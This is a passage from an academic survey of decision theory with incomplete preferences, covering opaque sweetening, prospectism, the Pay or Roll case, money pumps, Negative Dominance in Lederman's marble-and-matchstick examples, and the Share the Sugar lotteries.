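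Doody motivates the principle with a simpler case. Someone who already holds the plain box, still closed, can have either a dollar or a lottery ticket with, say, a one-in-ten chance of paying ten dollars. Compared with the ticket, the dollar leaves her a dollar better off nine times in ten and nine dollars worse off one time in ten, so the gain and the loss, weighted by their probabilities, are both ninety cents. If she would be indifferent between the dollar and the ticket without the box, she should be indifferent with it, because she has the same holiday whichever she picks, even though she doesn't know which holiday it is.

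One objection is that two holidays together may be worth less than the sum of their separate values. A second week off work could be hard to arrange, in which case the ski week she gains on heads is worth less than the one she loses on tails. Doody's argument assumes that she values the prizes independently of each other, and if these prizes don't meet that assumption, others will. The Never Worse Principle is supposed to hold for every pair of prizes with a gap between them, so one suitable pair is enough for the argument.

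A defender of refusal could deny Orthogonal Equipoise instead, and Hare's deferentialism has to. Go back to the single button marked "A", and add a dollar to pushing it. Deferentialism may assign heads a completion that puts the ski week at 6 and tails one that puts it at 10, with nothing at 0 and the dollar worth 0.1 as before:

push for the ski week and a dollar: ½ × 6.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 3.1

leave the button alone: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5

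So she may refuse the dollar even though only one holiday is at stake and her chance of getting it is the same either way. Lederman gives a starker example about Mira, the collector of marbles and matchsticks. Under deferentialism, Mira may turn down a coin flip that would win her a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails. Few people who sympathise with refusing the dollar will want to accept this.

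Lederman also uses bets on one good at a time to argue against the principle behind the refusal. Suppose Mira values each extra matchstick as much as the last, and each extra marble as much as the last, and that she neither seeks nor avoids risk.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in matchsticks | Lose 4 matchsticks | Win 4 matchsticks |
| Bet in marbles | Lose 2 marbles | Win 4 marbles |

On average, the first bet wins Mira nothing and the second wins her one marble. Someone with her attitudes should treat each bet as equivalent to its average, so she should prefer the bet in marbles. But she plausibly has a gap between losing four matchsticks and losing two marbles, and another between winning four matchsticks and winning four marbles. Under the Never Worse Principle, she could then take either bet. A defender of the principle has to say either that Mira may decline to treat even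 a bet in marbles alone as worth its average, or that her preferences may be intransitive.

Doody thinks defenders of the Never Worse Principle should give up transitivity. The button example illustrates what this involves. Suppose a defender agrees that a small bonus determines preference whenever steps 1 and 2 call for indifference. The prize-winner then prefers the sweetened box to pushing only "A" with fifty cents added, because the box comes with fifty cents more. She also prefers pushing only "A" with fifty cents over the plain box, which comes with no money. But she does not prefer the sweetened box to the plain box.

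A trader can exploit this. The agent starts with the sweetened box and swaps it for the plain one. She then pays ten cents to exchange the plain box for pushing only "A" with fifty cents, and another ten to get back the sweetened box. She has lost twenty cents for certain. She could have avoided the loss by declining the first swap, which she regarded only as permissible, but she wanted to make the other two. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody grants that agents with gaps in their preferences are already open to money pumps, but argues that the money pump for transitivity is more serious.

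### Holidays, hospital and the Sure-Thing Principle

Francis and Gustafsson's own argument needs neither amounts of value nor the assumption that two prizes are worth the sum of their parts. It concerns *coin-flip indifference*. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if, when two states are equally likely, she doesn't care which state yields which prize. The dispute over the boxes is largely about whether the prize-winner must be coin-flip indifferent between the ski week and the beach week. If so, she must take the box with the added dollar.

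They assume that rational preferences are transitive and satisfy the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which goes back to Savage. Under this principle, if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, the agent should ignore those states and compare the gambles as if one of the other states were certain to occur.

Their third assumption is that if one prize is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, she should be coin-flip indifferent between them. Francis and Gustafsson give the example of poison, which is worse in every respect than an apple or an orange. For the prize-winner, let C be a week in hospital. If a fair coin decides between skiing and hospital, she shouldn't care which one heads gives her.

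The argument then runs through four gambles on a fair die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both yield the beach week on 3 or 4, so she can ignore that column. What remains is the ski week and the hospital in opposite positions. She is indifferent.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 agree on 5 or 6. In the other columns, the beach week and the hospital have changed places, and she is indifferent again.
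3. Gambles 3 and 4 agree on 1 or 2 and otherwise differ by a swap of the ski week and the hospital. She is indifferent here too.
4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
5. Those two gambles agree on 5 or 6. Ignoring that column leaves the ski week and the beach week in opposite positions, so she must be coin-flip indifferent between the two holidays.

She never compares skiing with the beach until step 5. Every swap before that is between a holiday and something plainly worse.

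An obvious objection is that the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, since it requires her to ignore which state yields which prize. Francis and Gustafsson reply that opaque sweetening was supposed to cast doubt on such reasoning only where preferences have gaps. The assumption covers only prizes that are easy to compare, and to deny it "we would have to throw out stochastic reasoning almost entirely". They add that one exception would lead to others. If she is not coin-flip indifferent between the two holidays, then for any third prize, she must also fail to be coin-flip indifferent between it and at least one of the holidays. If the third prize is hospital, for example, then for at least one of the holidays she would have to care whether heads means hospital and tails means the holiday, or the reverse.

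Francis and Gustafsson also deny that the argument commits her to ranking the holidays. The worry is that perhaps she can ignore the order of skiing and hospital only because skiing is better than hospital by the same amount on heads as on tails. If there is such an amount for each holiday, she could rank the holidays by comparing the amounts. Francis and Gustafsson accept that there may be such amounts but deny that they must all lie on one scale. She can know that skiing is better than hospital by the same amount on heads as on tails without being able to compare skiing with the beach.

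Someone could reject the Sure-Thing Principle, which has well-known opponents. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described preferences that violate it, typically because the outcome two gambles share in some state makes one of them a sure thing, and people will give up a lot for certainty. Francis and Gustafsson are not persuaded that such preferences are rational, and *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that there are compelling money pumps for independence, the corresponding axiom about lotteries, as well as for transitivity and completeness. A defender of preference gaps has to resist the argument for completeness anyway, and so may be less impressed by the other two. But someone who defends refusing the bonus will find the Sure-Thing Principle awkward to give up. She holds that gambles should be compared state by state, which gives her no reason to consider states in which they have the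 same outcome.

She has a better case against transitivity. If she compares the four gambles column by column, she finds no gaps in the first three comparisons but two between gambles 1 and 4, so it is not surprising that she is indifferent at each step but torn between the first gamble and the last. Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling for agents with gaps than for others, but they still find it more compelling than the principle that allows her to refuse the bonus.

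Defenders of refusal face a further obstacle if two tied options must compare in the same way with everything else, as the small-improvement test assumes. Ties are then transitive, so a defender who accepts this assumption cannot grant all three indifferences and reject only the step that joins them. She has to say that one of the early comparisons was not a tie, even though the options differed only in whether she goes to hospital on a low number or a high one.

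## Paying for a box or rolling a die: cases against prospectism

The arguments from simpler bets are a problem for anyone who lets the prize-winner refuse the bonus. Doody, who devised one of them, also has a case against prospectism, which permits only options that have the highest expected utility on some coherent completion of the agent's preferences.

In *Pay or Roll*, the bonus is twenty dollars, and the prize-winner's preferential gap is wide enough that adding this bonus to either holiday does not make her prefer it to the other. A coin toss has again determined which holiday is in which box. This time she must either pay $2.50 for the sweetened box or roll a fair die for free. If the die lands on 1, she gets the plain box, and on any other number she gets the sweetened one.

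| | Heads, die on 1 | Heads, die on 2–6 | Tails, die on 1 | Tails, die on 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

Both options give her an even chance of each holiday, so on every completion the holidays contribute the same amount to each side. That leaves the money:

pay: $17.50 for certain

roll: ⅚ × $20 + ⅙ × $0 ≈ $16.67

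Doody assumes that she values such sums in proportion to their size and independently of the holidays, and that she is risk-neutral. On every completion, having the sweetened box rather than the plain one is then worth twenty dollars to her before she knows how the coin landed. A one-in-six risk of getting the plain box therefore lowers the value of her prospect by a sixth of that, about $3.33, and prospectism requires her to pay any smaller fee to avoid the risk. The fee here is 83 cents smaller, so paying is better on every completion and prospectism forbids the roll.

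Comparing the columns suggests otherwise. If the die lands on 2 to 6, rolling gets her the same holiday as paying, with $2.50 more. If it lands on 1, she gets the other holiday and no money, and she has a preferential gap between that and the result of paying. So rolling never gives her an outcome she disprefers to the result of paying, and it has a five-in-six chance of giving her one she prefers.

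These odds can be made more lopsided. If a hundred-sided die gives her the plain box only on a 1, prospectism requires her to pay any fee below twenty cents rather than roll, although she is 99% sure that rolling would leave her better off. This verdict is less alarming than it sounds, because the amount at stake shrinks as that probability grows. The case also works for some other attitudes to money. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* uses a one-dollar bonus and compares 85 cents for certain with a five-in-six chance of a dollar. If she is somewhat fond of risk, a smaller fee gives the same result. The case fails only for someone who prefers that gamble to almost any sure amount below a dollar.

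### Something to say for the roll

One option *predominates* over another if the agent disprefers its outcome in no state and prefers it in at least one. Weak dominance also rules out gaps. Rolling predominates over paying but does not weakly dominate it, because there are gaps when the die lands on 1.

Under the *Principle of Predominance*, an agent may choose an option that predominates over all the others. The principle only permits this choice. A version that required it would lead to the circle of red, white and blue tickets.

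Hare's deferentialism permits rolling the die. Suppose again that each dollar adds 0.1 to the utility of a holiday. Suppose also that the completion assigned to heads gives the ski week a utility of 6 and the beach week a utility of 10, and that the completion assigned to tails reverses those numbers. Paying then yields 7.75 in every state. Rolling yields 10 if the die lands on 1 and 8 otherwise, which averages about 8.33.

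Prospectism already violates the Never Worse Principle in the original puzzle, but there a prospectist can reply that any reason the prize-winner could give for taking the plain box is also a reason for taking the other box.

In *Pay or Roll*, the agent can say a lot in favor of the forbidden option. She will probably get $20 instead of $17.50. She will probably get something she prefers to what she would otherwise have had, and she cannot get anything she disprefers to it. None of this is true of paying, because two options can't predominate over each other. Hare's argument from reasons therefore no longer explains why the forbidden option is forbidden. The prospectist also has to reject Weak Link, the principle that permits an option when the agent has some reason to choose it and knows that no alternative is more valuable. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* had offered prospectists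 that principle to keep some connection between rational choice and actual value.

### Whether the reasons for rolling have any weight

The obvious reply is that the reasons for rolling are real but outweighed. Paying guarantees $17.50, which is worth more to her than a five-in-six chance of twenty dollars. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* answers with an example meant to show that prospectism never gives any weight to how the options compare state by state. With the sums used here, it involves three options:

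- the sweetened box, with its bonus cut to the amount she values exactly as much as a five-in-six chance of twenty dollars, about $16.67
- the plain box, together with a ticket that pays twenty dollars unless the die lands on 1
- the original roll.

The plain box with the ticket has the same prospect as the roll, so prospectism lets her choose either of them over the reduced box, or the reduced box over either of them. But the plain box with the ticket never gives her anything she prefers to the contents of the reduced box, because it always holds the other holiday. The roll usually brings her the same holiday as the reduced box and more money, which she prefers. This gives her an additional reason to choose the roll, yet it makes no difference to what she may do. Doody doubts that something can be a reason if it can never affect a verdict.

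A prospectist can argue that these comparisons add nothing because they only summarise considerations that the theory has already counted. The prospectist can support this with the method that Francis and Gustafsson apply to careers, which takes one respect at a time. When the die lands on 1, rolling swaps skiing for the beach on heads and the beach for skiing on tails. With a fair coin these swaps cancel, leaving only the money. Rolling gains her $2.50 five times in six and loses her $17.50 one time in six, an average loss of 83 cents. If she looks only at whole outcomes, the change of holiday hides the $17.50 loss, because she sees a gap between the outcomes and counts it as no loss. This would explain why rolling looks safer than it is.

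The three coloured tickets also make it hard to give the comparisons any weight. All three have the same prospect, and each predominates over one of the others. If predominance counted even slightly towards what she should prefer, no other reason would count against it here, and her preferences would be cyclic. Doody could answer that such reasons can justify a choice but never require it. That answer is coherent, but it means the reasons can defeat a guaranteed advantage in money without being able to break a tie.

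Doody found that requiring the sweetened box in the original puzzle while permitting the roll in *Pay or Roll* has odd results. Suppose the sweetened box comes with two dollars, and the prize-winner may add either one dollar or a lottery ticket to the plain box. The ticket has a tiny chance of paying a million dollars, and she would rather have the dollar. If she adds the dollar, the plain box still never does better than the sweetened box, so she must prefer the sweetened box. If she adds the ticket, the plain box is never worse and might be far better, so she need not prefer the sweetened box. The addition she likes less therefore makes the plain box easier to choose. Her preferences also violate transitivity, because she prefers the sweetened box to the plain box with the dollar, and the plain box with the dollar to the plain box with the ticket, but does not prefer the sweetened box to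 the plain box with the ticket.

### Four options and a second contradiction

The first inconsistency proof relied on Neutrality and the Never Worse Principle, and each side already had a reason to reject one of them. Doody builds a second proof from principles that are meant to be harder to reject.

The *Never Worse, Likely Better Principle* replaces the Never Worse Principle. If an option is never worse than an alternative and has a more than 50% chance of being better, rationality does not require the agent to prefer the alternative. This principle is weaker because it applies to fewer options, and two options can never both meet its condition relative to each other.

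*Orthogonal Equipoise*, from the argument about the two buttons, replaces Neutrality. It requires indifference when possible gains and losses balance on average and no state contains a gap. It relies only on comparisons between outcomes in the same state, so it avoids the comparisons across states that Neutrality's critics dislike.

The proof also uses weak dominance, transitivity for preference and for indifference, and Sensitivity to Sweetening, the rule that whatever she prefers to one of two tied options she must prefer to the other. It places two options between paying and rolling:

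| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 | Average money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | $17.50 |
| Plain box and $17 | B + $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 | $17 |
| Plain box and ticket | B | B + $20.25 | A | A + $20.25 | About $16.88 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 | About $16.67 |

1. *She must prefer paying to the plain box and $17.* This is the argument about the two buttons again, with $17 added to every holiday. The boxes would tie if both came with $17, and paying gives her another fifty cents.
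2. *She must prefer the plain box and $17 to the plain box and ticket.* A five-in-six chance of $20.25 is worth $16.875 to her. By Orthogonal Equipoise, the ticket and that sum remain equally good when the same closed box comes with each. Seventeen dollars is more than $16.875, so by dominance she must prefer it.
3. *She must prefer the plain box and ticket to the roll.* Suppose first that the ticket pays only $20. The two options then agree when the die lands on 1. When it lands on 2 to 6, they yield opposite holidays, each with $20. Doody divides this choice into one bet on the beach week and another on the ski week. In the beach bet, the plain box wins on heads and the roll wins on tails, so Orthogonal Equipoise requires indifference. The ski bet is the reverse, and she must be indifferent there too. Switching both bets, one after the other, turns the plain box with its $20 ticket into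 the roll, so these two options tie. Raising the ticket's payout to $20.25 improves the plain box whenever the die lands on 2 to 6 and never makes it worse.
4. *By transitivity, she must prefer paying to rolling.* But rolling is never worse and is five-sixths likely to be better, so by the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle she need not prefer paying.

The last column shows why a prospectist accepts the first three steps. All four options give an even chance of each holiday, so prospectism ranks them by their average money. The prospectist must reject the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle and, in Doody's view, explain why it seems right. The existing objections to the Never Worse Principle may not apply here, since they depended on each box supporting the case for the other. The hidden loss of $17.50 is probably the best explanation, though it will not convince anyone who thinks only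 whole outcomes should be compared.

People who favour principles like the Never Worse Principle can give up transitivity, as Doody advises, or reject Orthogonal Equipoise. Doody remarks that Orthogonal Equipoise would gain support if deferentialism entailed it, but the version of deferentialism that allows a free choice of completion for each state does not. This version lets the prize-winner refuse a dollar for pushing a single button, even when only one holiday is at stake. A deferentialist can therefore reject the first step of the proof and still hold that rolling the die is permissible.

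A more drastic response is that people should resolve the gaps in their preferences before asking decision theory for advice. Doody doubts that anyone could resolve all of them, or that having some is a flaw.

### Peterson's weak money pump

Doody's complaint is that prospectism forbids too much. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that it permits too much. The objection needs neither closed boxes nor a coin. Suppose the prize-winner holds A+, the ski week with a dollar, and a trader offers her three swaps:

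1. She may swap A+ for B, because some completion ranks B above A+.
2. She may swap B for A, because another completion ranks A above B.
3. She prefers A+ to A, so she may pay ten cents to get A+ back.

She ends up with what she had at the start, minus ten cents. Prospectism permitted every swap, even though she could have foreseen this loss. Peterson argues that we should reject any theory that permits a person to make choices she knows will lead to a sure loss.

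The pump is "weak" because prospectism also lets her keep A+, in which case she doesn't lose the ten cents. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* treats such a pump as less serious than the one against circular preferences, because a theory that fails to prevent a loss is less objectionable than one that forces her into it. Almost any view that lets a torn person choose either option leaves her open to a weak pump. Peterson's argument therefore gives little reason to prefer deferentialism, which permits the same three swaps. The argument is an objection to free choice across a gap, so a defender of gaps needs to answer it whatever she thinks about the boxes.

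One answer is a bias towards the status quo. Peterson mentions an unpublished proposal by Nicolas Espinoza that a person should swap what she has only for something equally good or better. She would then refuse the first swap, since B is neither.

### Counting the completions

*Ensemble prospectism* blocks the first swap by changing Hare's rule. Under prospectism, one favourable completion is enough to make an option permissible. Under the refined rule, the agent treats each ranking that her completions allow as a ballot and applies a voting rule, and only the winner is permissible. She must use the same voting rule throughout a series of choices and may not break ties at random, or her choices could still form a cycle.

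The paper illustrates the rule with the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Her preference for A+ over A leaves three possible rankings without ties:

| Option | Points if A+ is first and B second | Points if B is first and A+ second | Points if A+ is first and A second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski week with a dollar (A+) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Beach week (B) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
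| Ski week (A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A+ wins, so she may not swap it for B, and the pump never starts.

This protection has a serious drawback. When she can see both prizes, she must now take the ski week with a dollar over the beach week, although she has no preference between them. The rule in effect replaces her incomplete preferences with a complete ranking whenever she has to act. That ranking also depends on which options are counted. If we add a fourth option, the beach week minus a dollar, there are six possible rankings, and A+ and B tie at 14 points each. A+ came out ahead before because the list included a worse version of the ski week but no worse version of the beach week.

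*Ensemble prospectism* also argues that the rule gives her a better-than-even chance of choosing whichever option has the higher utility. It compares her choice to a puzzle in which someone sees one of two unknown numbers and must guess whether it is the larger. A guesser who picks a random threshold, and calls the visible number larger only if it exceeds the threshold, will be right more than half the time. Here, A serves as the threshold. But the comparison treats her as inferring preferences she has yet to discover, and if her gap is a real absence of preference, neither option has the higher utility.

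The refined rule still requires the prize-winner to pay $2.50 in *Pay or Roll*. The paper works out the rule only for options without uncertainty, but the natural extension is to rank gambles by their expected utility on each completion and then count the rankings. Every completion ranks paying above rolling, so paying wins under the Borda count or a simple plurality vote.

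## Preferring a gamble when none of its prizes is preferred

In the puzzle of the two closed boxes, dominance settles the choice once we swap the plain box's possible holidays. No such rearrangement helps in the main case Lederman describes, because there is a preferential gap between every possible result of one option and every possible result of the other.

The case concerns Mira, the collector who can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks. She is just as torn about giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone now offers her a coin flip called the *Hard Game*:

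| | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +4 | −2 |
| Tails | −2 | +4 |

Mira gains an average of one matchstick and one marble from the game, since ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1 for each. As in her earlier bets, she values each good in proportion to its amount and is neutral about risk. She would gladly accept a free matchstick and a free marble, so it seems she should prefer the game to keeping what she has. But she will actually make one of two trades, and she prefers neither to keeping what she has.

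The first line of thought relies on *Expectationalism*, which requires someone like Mira to prefer a game whenever she would prefer to receive its average for certain. The second relies on *Negative Dominance*, which permits an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Keeping what she has counts as a gamble with a single prize.

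Lederman supports Negative Dominance by asking what could explain a preference for the game. Some people enjoy coin flips, or are glad to have a coin decide for them, and the principle makes an exception for them. Mira has no such feelings, so a preference for the game would have to come from its prizes, and she doesn't prefer either of those.

In a second argument, we offer her three options at once: keep what she has, trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or trade two matchsticks for four marbles. She has no preference among them, and it seems that she may take any of them. Before she chooses, we replace the two trades with a coin flip between them. Under Expectationalism, she must now take the flip, but it would be strange if a coin she doesn't care about could turn a hard choice into an easy one.

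Negative Dominance is also uncontroversial for agents with complete preferences. For them it amounts to the rule that if every prize of one gamble is at least as good as every prize of another, the first gamble is at least as good as the second.

The average also leaves out how gains and losses are combined in each outcome. In Lederman's *Easy Game*, Mira gains four of each item on heads and loses two of each on tails. The averages are the same as in the Hard Game, but heads is plainly good for her and tails bad. She might well want to play the Easy Game and still hesitate over the Hard Game.

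### Why Negative Dominance allows the dollar

The Never Worse Principle compares prizes only within a state. Negative Dominance compares every prize of one option with every prize of the other, so it applies to fewer choices. The prize-winner prefers the ski week with a dollar to the ski week without one. The sweetened box could contain the first and the other box the second, though never in the same state. Negative Dominance therefore allows her to prefer the sweetened box.

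Anyone who accepts the Never Worse Principle must agree that Mira may keep what she has, since she prefers neither result of the game. Deferentialism also permits this. But someone can accept Negative Dominance and still think the prize-winner must take the dollar. Lederman does not think the usual arguments for taking the dollar settle Mira's case.

One of those arguments appeals to stochastic dominance, which never requires a preference that Negative Dominance forbids. When Russell's matching of prizes shows that one gamble dominates another, at least one of the dominant gamble's prizes is better than the prize it is matched with, which is all Negative Dominance requires. In the Hard Game, we can match the two trades only with what Mira already has, and neither trade is better than that.

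### From bets on one good to the Hard Game

Lederman would find it easy to give up Expectationalism if it were the only principle that conflicted with Negative Dominance. But two weaker principles lead to the same verdict.

*Unidimensional Expectations* covers only games in which one good varies. If all the prizes of a game include the same number of marbles, Mira should treat the game as equal to that number of marbles plus the average number of matchsticks, and the same holds with the goods reversed. This does little more than describe someone who values each good in proportion to its amount and is neutral about risk.

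The other principle is *Independence*, the axiom about mixing lotteries that the multi-utility theorem assumes. It implies that if we replace part of a gamble with something equally good, the new gamble is exactly as good as the original.

The derivation uses two games with a fair four-sided die:

| Die | Die Roll | Improved Die Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
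| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles |

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira should be indifferent between that bet and keeping what she has. The same goes for an even chance of winning or losing four marbles.
2. The Die Roll is an even mixture of those two bets. By Independence, she should be indifferent between the Die Roll and keeping what she has.
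3. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to the result of a 2 and four matchsticks to the result of a 4. These are pure gains, so she should prefer it to the Die Roll, and therefore to keeping what she has.
4. On a 2 or a 3, the Improved Die Roll gives her four marbles, and she either loses four matchsticks or loses none. By Unidimensional Expectations, this half of the game is as good as four marbles in exchange for two matchsticks.
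5. On a 1 or a 4, it gives her four matchsticks, and she either loses four marbles or loses none. This half is as good as four matchsticks in exchange for two marbles.
6. By Independence, the Improved Die Roll is as good as an even chance of those two trades, which is the Hard Game. So she should prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has.

Negative Dominance forbids that conclusion, but it doesn't forbid the preference in step 3. The Improved Die Roll might give Mira four matchsticks for nothing, which she prefers to what she has. Steps 4 and 5 average those clear gains with trades, leaving two results, neither of which she prefers. A defender of Negative Dominance has reason to suspect the averaging, because it removes the prizes that could explain the preference in step 3.

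Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that the conflict also arises for people who, unlike Mira, value each extra marble less than the one before or dislike risk in bets on one good. Two assumptions can replace Unidimensional Expectations. First, for any bet in which only one good varies, some sure amount of that good, between the worst and best results, is as good to the person as the bet. Second, if she prefers one amount to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and third is as good to her as the second.

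The proof also allows for firm exchange rates at the extremes, where a large enough offer in either direction settles Mira's preference. But it requires gaps in her preferences both when she would give up marbles for matchsticks and when she would give up matchsticks for marbles. Someone could avoid the conflict by insisting that a rational person has gaps in only one direction, but it is hard to see why Mira must have a settled rate for buying marbles if she has none for selling them.

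### Keeping Negative Dominance and restricting Independence

Defenders of Independence already have a general theory, which represents the agent by a set of utility functions. Lederman develops a rival theory for those who would rather keep Negative Dominance. Its central principle, *Good Expectations*, applies only to games with no gaps between their prizes, and requires the agent to be indifferent between such a game and its average.

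Every game in which only one good varies meets this condition, so Unidimensional Expectations follows. The Easy Game also meets it, because Mira prefers the result on heads to the result on tails. She should therefore treat the game as a gain of one matchstick and one marble, and play. The Hard Game does not meet the condition, because she is torn between its two trades. Good Expectations therefore does not apply to it, and Negative Dominance rules out preferring to play.

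Lederman proves that Good Expectations, stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance are consistent with preference gaps like Mira's. The theory combining these three principles requires the prize-winner to take the sweetened box but allows Mira to turn down the Hard Game. It keeps only a weakened form of Independence, so anyone who accepts it must reject either step 2 or the conclusion that the Improved Die Roll and the Hard Game are equally good. Lederman thinks it is more plausible to reject the second.

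Lederman is not yet satisfied with this theory, because it doesn't explain why Independence should fail there. Decision theorists have rejected Independence before, usually to allow for the preference for certainty that Allais described. They typically hold that such caution is permissible, so a person without it may satisfy Independence. Mira lacks this caution but would still have to violate Independence, so the earlier objections give no reason to reject the axiom in her case.

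### Salary and holiday

Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance is false and offer a counterexample about a job. You can choose the plain package or a mystery package whose contents depend on a fair coin toss.

| | Salary | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Plain package | $160,000 | 35 |
| Mystery package, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
| Mystery package, tails | $200,000 | 5 |

The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and holiday in proportion to their amounts, the plain package is better on average in both respects, and you would presumably prefer it. Yet if you knew which of the other two packages you would get, you might have no preference between it and the plain package. Negative Dominance would then rule out preferring the plain package to the mystery package.

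Francis and Gustafsson explain the preference with the method they used for the lawyer and the poet. You care about salary and holiday, and the plain package is better on average in both. They object that Negative Dominance involves the same "overall-ranking fetish" as the argument for refusing the dollar.

The example has the same structure as Mira's, but here the sure option has the better averages. This makes the verdict easier to accept, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Many people would choose the plain package because they dislike gambling with their income or would be miserable with five days of holiday, but the example excludes both motives. We can test whether they still influence us by reducing the plain package to $140,000 and 25 days. The mystery package is then better on average by $10,000 and five days, so the same reasoning favours the gamble. Someone who was sure about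 the first choice but hesitates over the second was probably not relying on averages alone.

Their other counterexample comes from population ethics and is less open to this suspicion. It uses a theory on which a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population makes two outcomes incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Consider three possible populations:

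- a medium-sized population with a modest quality of life
- a much smaller population with a higher quality of life
- a much larger population with a higher quality of life.

The medium population is incomparable with both the small and the large one, and its size is exactly halfway between theirs. A coin flip between the small and large populations has the same average size as the medium population and guarantees a higher quality of life. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the coin flip is better than the medium population, even though neither the small nor the large population is better than the medium one.

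This argument is harder to resist because the improvement in quality is certain, whereas in the Hard Game Mira cannot be sure of gaining something of one kind without giving up something of the other. Still, the argument assumes that a chance of fewer people can cancel a chance of more, even though each difference is large enough to prevent a comparison. A defender of Negative Dominance can reject that assumption for the same reason they can reject the averaging in Mira's case.

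### How prospectism handles the Hard Game

Prospectism sides with Francis and Gustafsson. Let m be the utility of a matchstick and n the utility of a marble on some completion, with both numbers positive and keeping what she has set at zero. If every item adds the same amount, the Hard Game's expected utility is:

½ × (4m − 2n) + ½ × (4n − 2m) = m + n

This is above zero on every such completion, so prospectism requires Mira to play if her only alternative is to keep what she has. If she must prefer whichever of two options she is required to choose, prospectism violates Negative Dominance.

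To see the gap at work, suppose that Mira accepts any trade that brings her at least three of one item for each of the other. Below that rate she is torn. Three of her completions are then:

| Utility of a matchstick and a marble | Trade for matchsticks | Trade for marbles | Hard Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade falls below zero on some completion, so she may refuse either one when it is the only trade on offer. But the game is above zero in every row.

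The table also supports a reply to the argument about the three-way choice. In every row at least one trade beats keeping what she has, so prospectism already forbids her to keep it when both trades are available. Replacing the trades with a coin flip therefore doesn't turn a hard choice into an easy one.

Lederman considers this reply when discussing Isaac Levi's similar rule and finds it implausible. Mira may keep what she has when only the first trade is available, or only the second, so it is odd to forbid this when both are available. The soured flip raised the same issue, and a prospectist who accepted the verdict there should accept this one. The more lenient rule, which permitted the soured flip, does worse. It lets Mira keep what she has in the three-way choice and then requires her to take the coin flip, which is the pattern that seemed strange.

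Another problem for prospectism is that it can require choosing an option that will probably turn out worse. Consider a game with a 60% chance of changing nothing, a 20% chance of winning nine matchsticks and losing three marbles, and a 20% chance of winning nine marbles and losing three matchsticks. Compare it with a sure gain of one matchstick and one marble. The game yields an average gain of 1.2 of each, so prospectism requires Mira to choose the game. Yet the sure gain has a 60% chance of turning out better, and if Mira is torn between it and each of the game's other two prizes, it has no chance of turning out worse.

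Lederman uses a case of this kind against Doody's principle about options that are never better and likely worse. Doody's *Pay or Roll* relied on how the holidays were distributed among the states. In Lederman's case the distribution makes no difference, so someone who dismissed the roll as an artifact of how the table arranges the holidays would need another explanation.

Repetition makes the prospectist's verdict look more sensible. If Mira could play the Hard Game a hundred times, with enough marbles and matchsticks to cover any early losses, she would finish with more of both as long as heads came up between 34 and 66 times, which has a chance of about 99.9%. Preferring the whole series is consistent with Negative Dominance, since many of its results are better than what she has. But because only the series makes a gain in both almost certain, she could accept it and still decline a single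 play, just as a cautious person might accept many favourable bets and refuse one.

### Two people, two lives and one coin

Mira's puzzle relies on amounts of two goods and on Independence. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) avoid both by replacing the goods with people. They ask which lottery is better, rather than which one somebody prefers.

Suppose a certain artist's life and a certain banker's life are incomparable. The artist has more creative freedom and the banker has more money, but a small raise for the artist would not settle which life is better. "Artist+" is the artist's life with a small improvement. A coin flip will decide the lives of two people under one of two lotteries.

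| | Split lottery, heads | Split lottery, tails | Shared lottery, heads | Shared lottery, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Artist+ | Banker |
| Second person | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

The split lottery always produces one artist and one banker. The shared lottery gives both people the same career, apart from the small improvement.

A world with two artists differs from a world with one artist and one banker only in one person's life, and the two lives that person might have are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues use a principle they call *Incomparability Transmission* to infer that the worlds are incomparable too. The same reasoning applies to a world with two bankers. A small enough improvement to one artist's life does not make the worlds comparable, so each possible outcome of the shared lottery is incomparable with each possible outcome of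 the split lottery. The version of Negative Dominance that concerns value then implies that the shared lottery is not better.

Looking at each person's chances leads to the opposite conclusion. The second person has an even chance of each life under both lotteries. The first person also has an even chance of each career under both, but the artist's life is slightly better under the shared lottery. The shared lottery therefore improves the first person's chances and leaves the second person's unchanged.

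Tarsney and colleagues turn this into a principle called *Personal Good*, which in effect applies stochastic dominance to each person's own chances. It covers two lotteries only if each possible person has the same chance of existing under both. The first lottery is then better than the second if, for every person and every life, it gives that person at least as high a chance of a life at least that good, and if for some person and some life the chance is higher.

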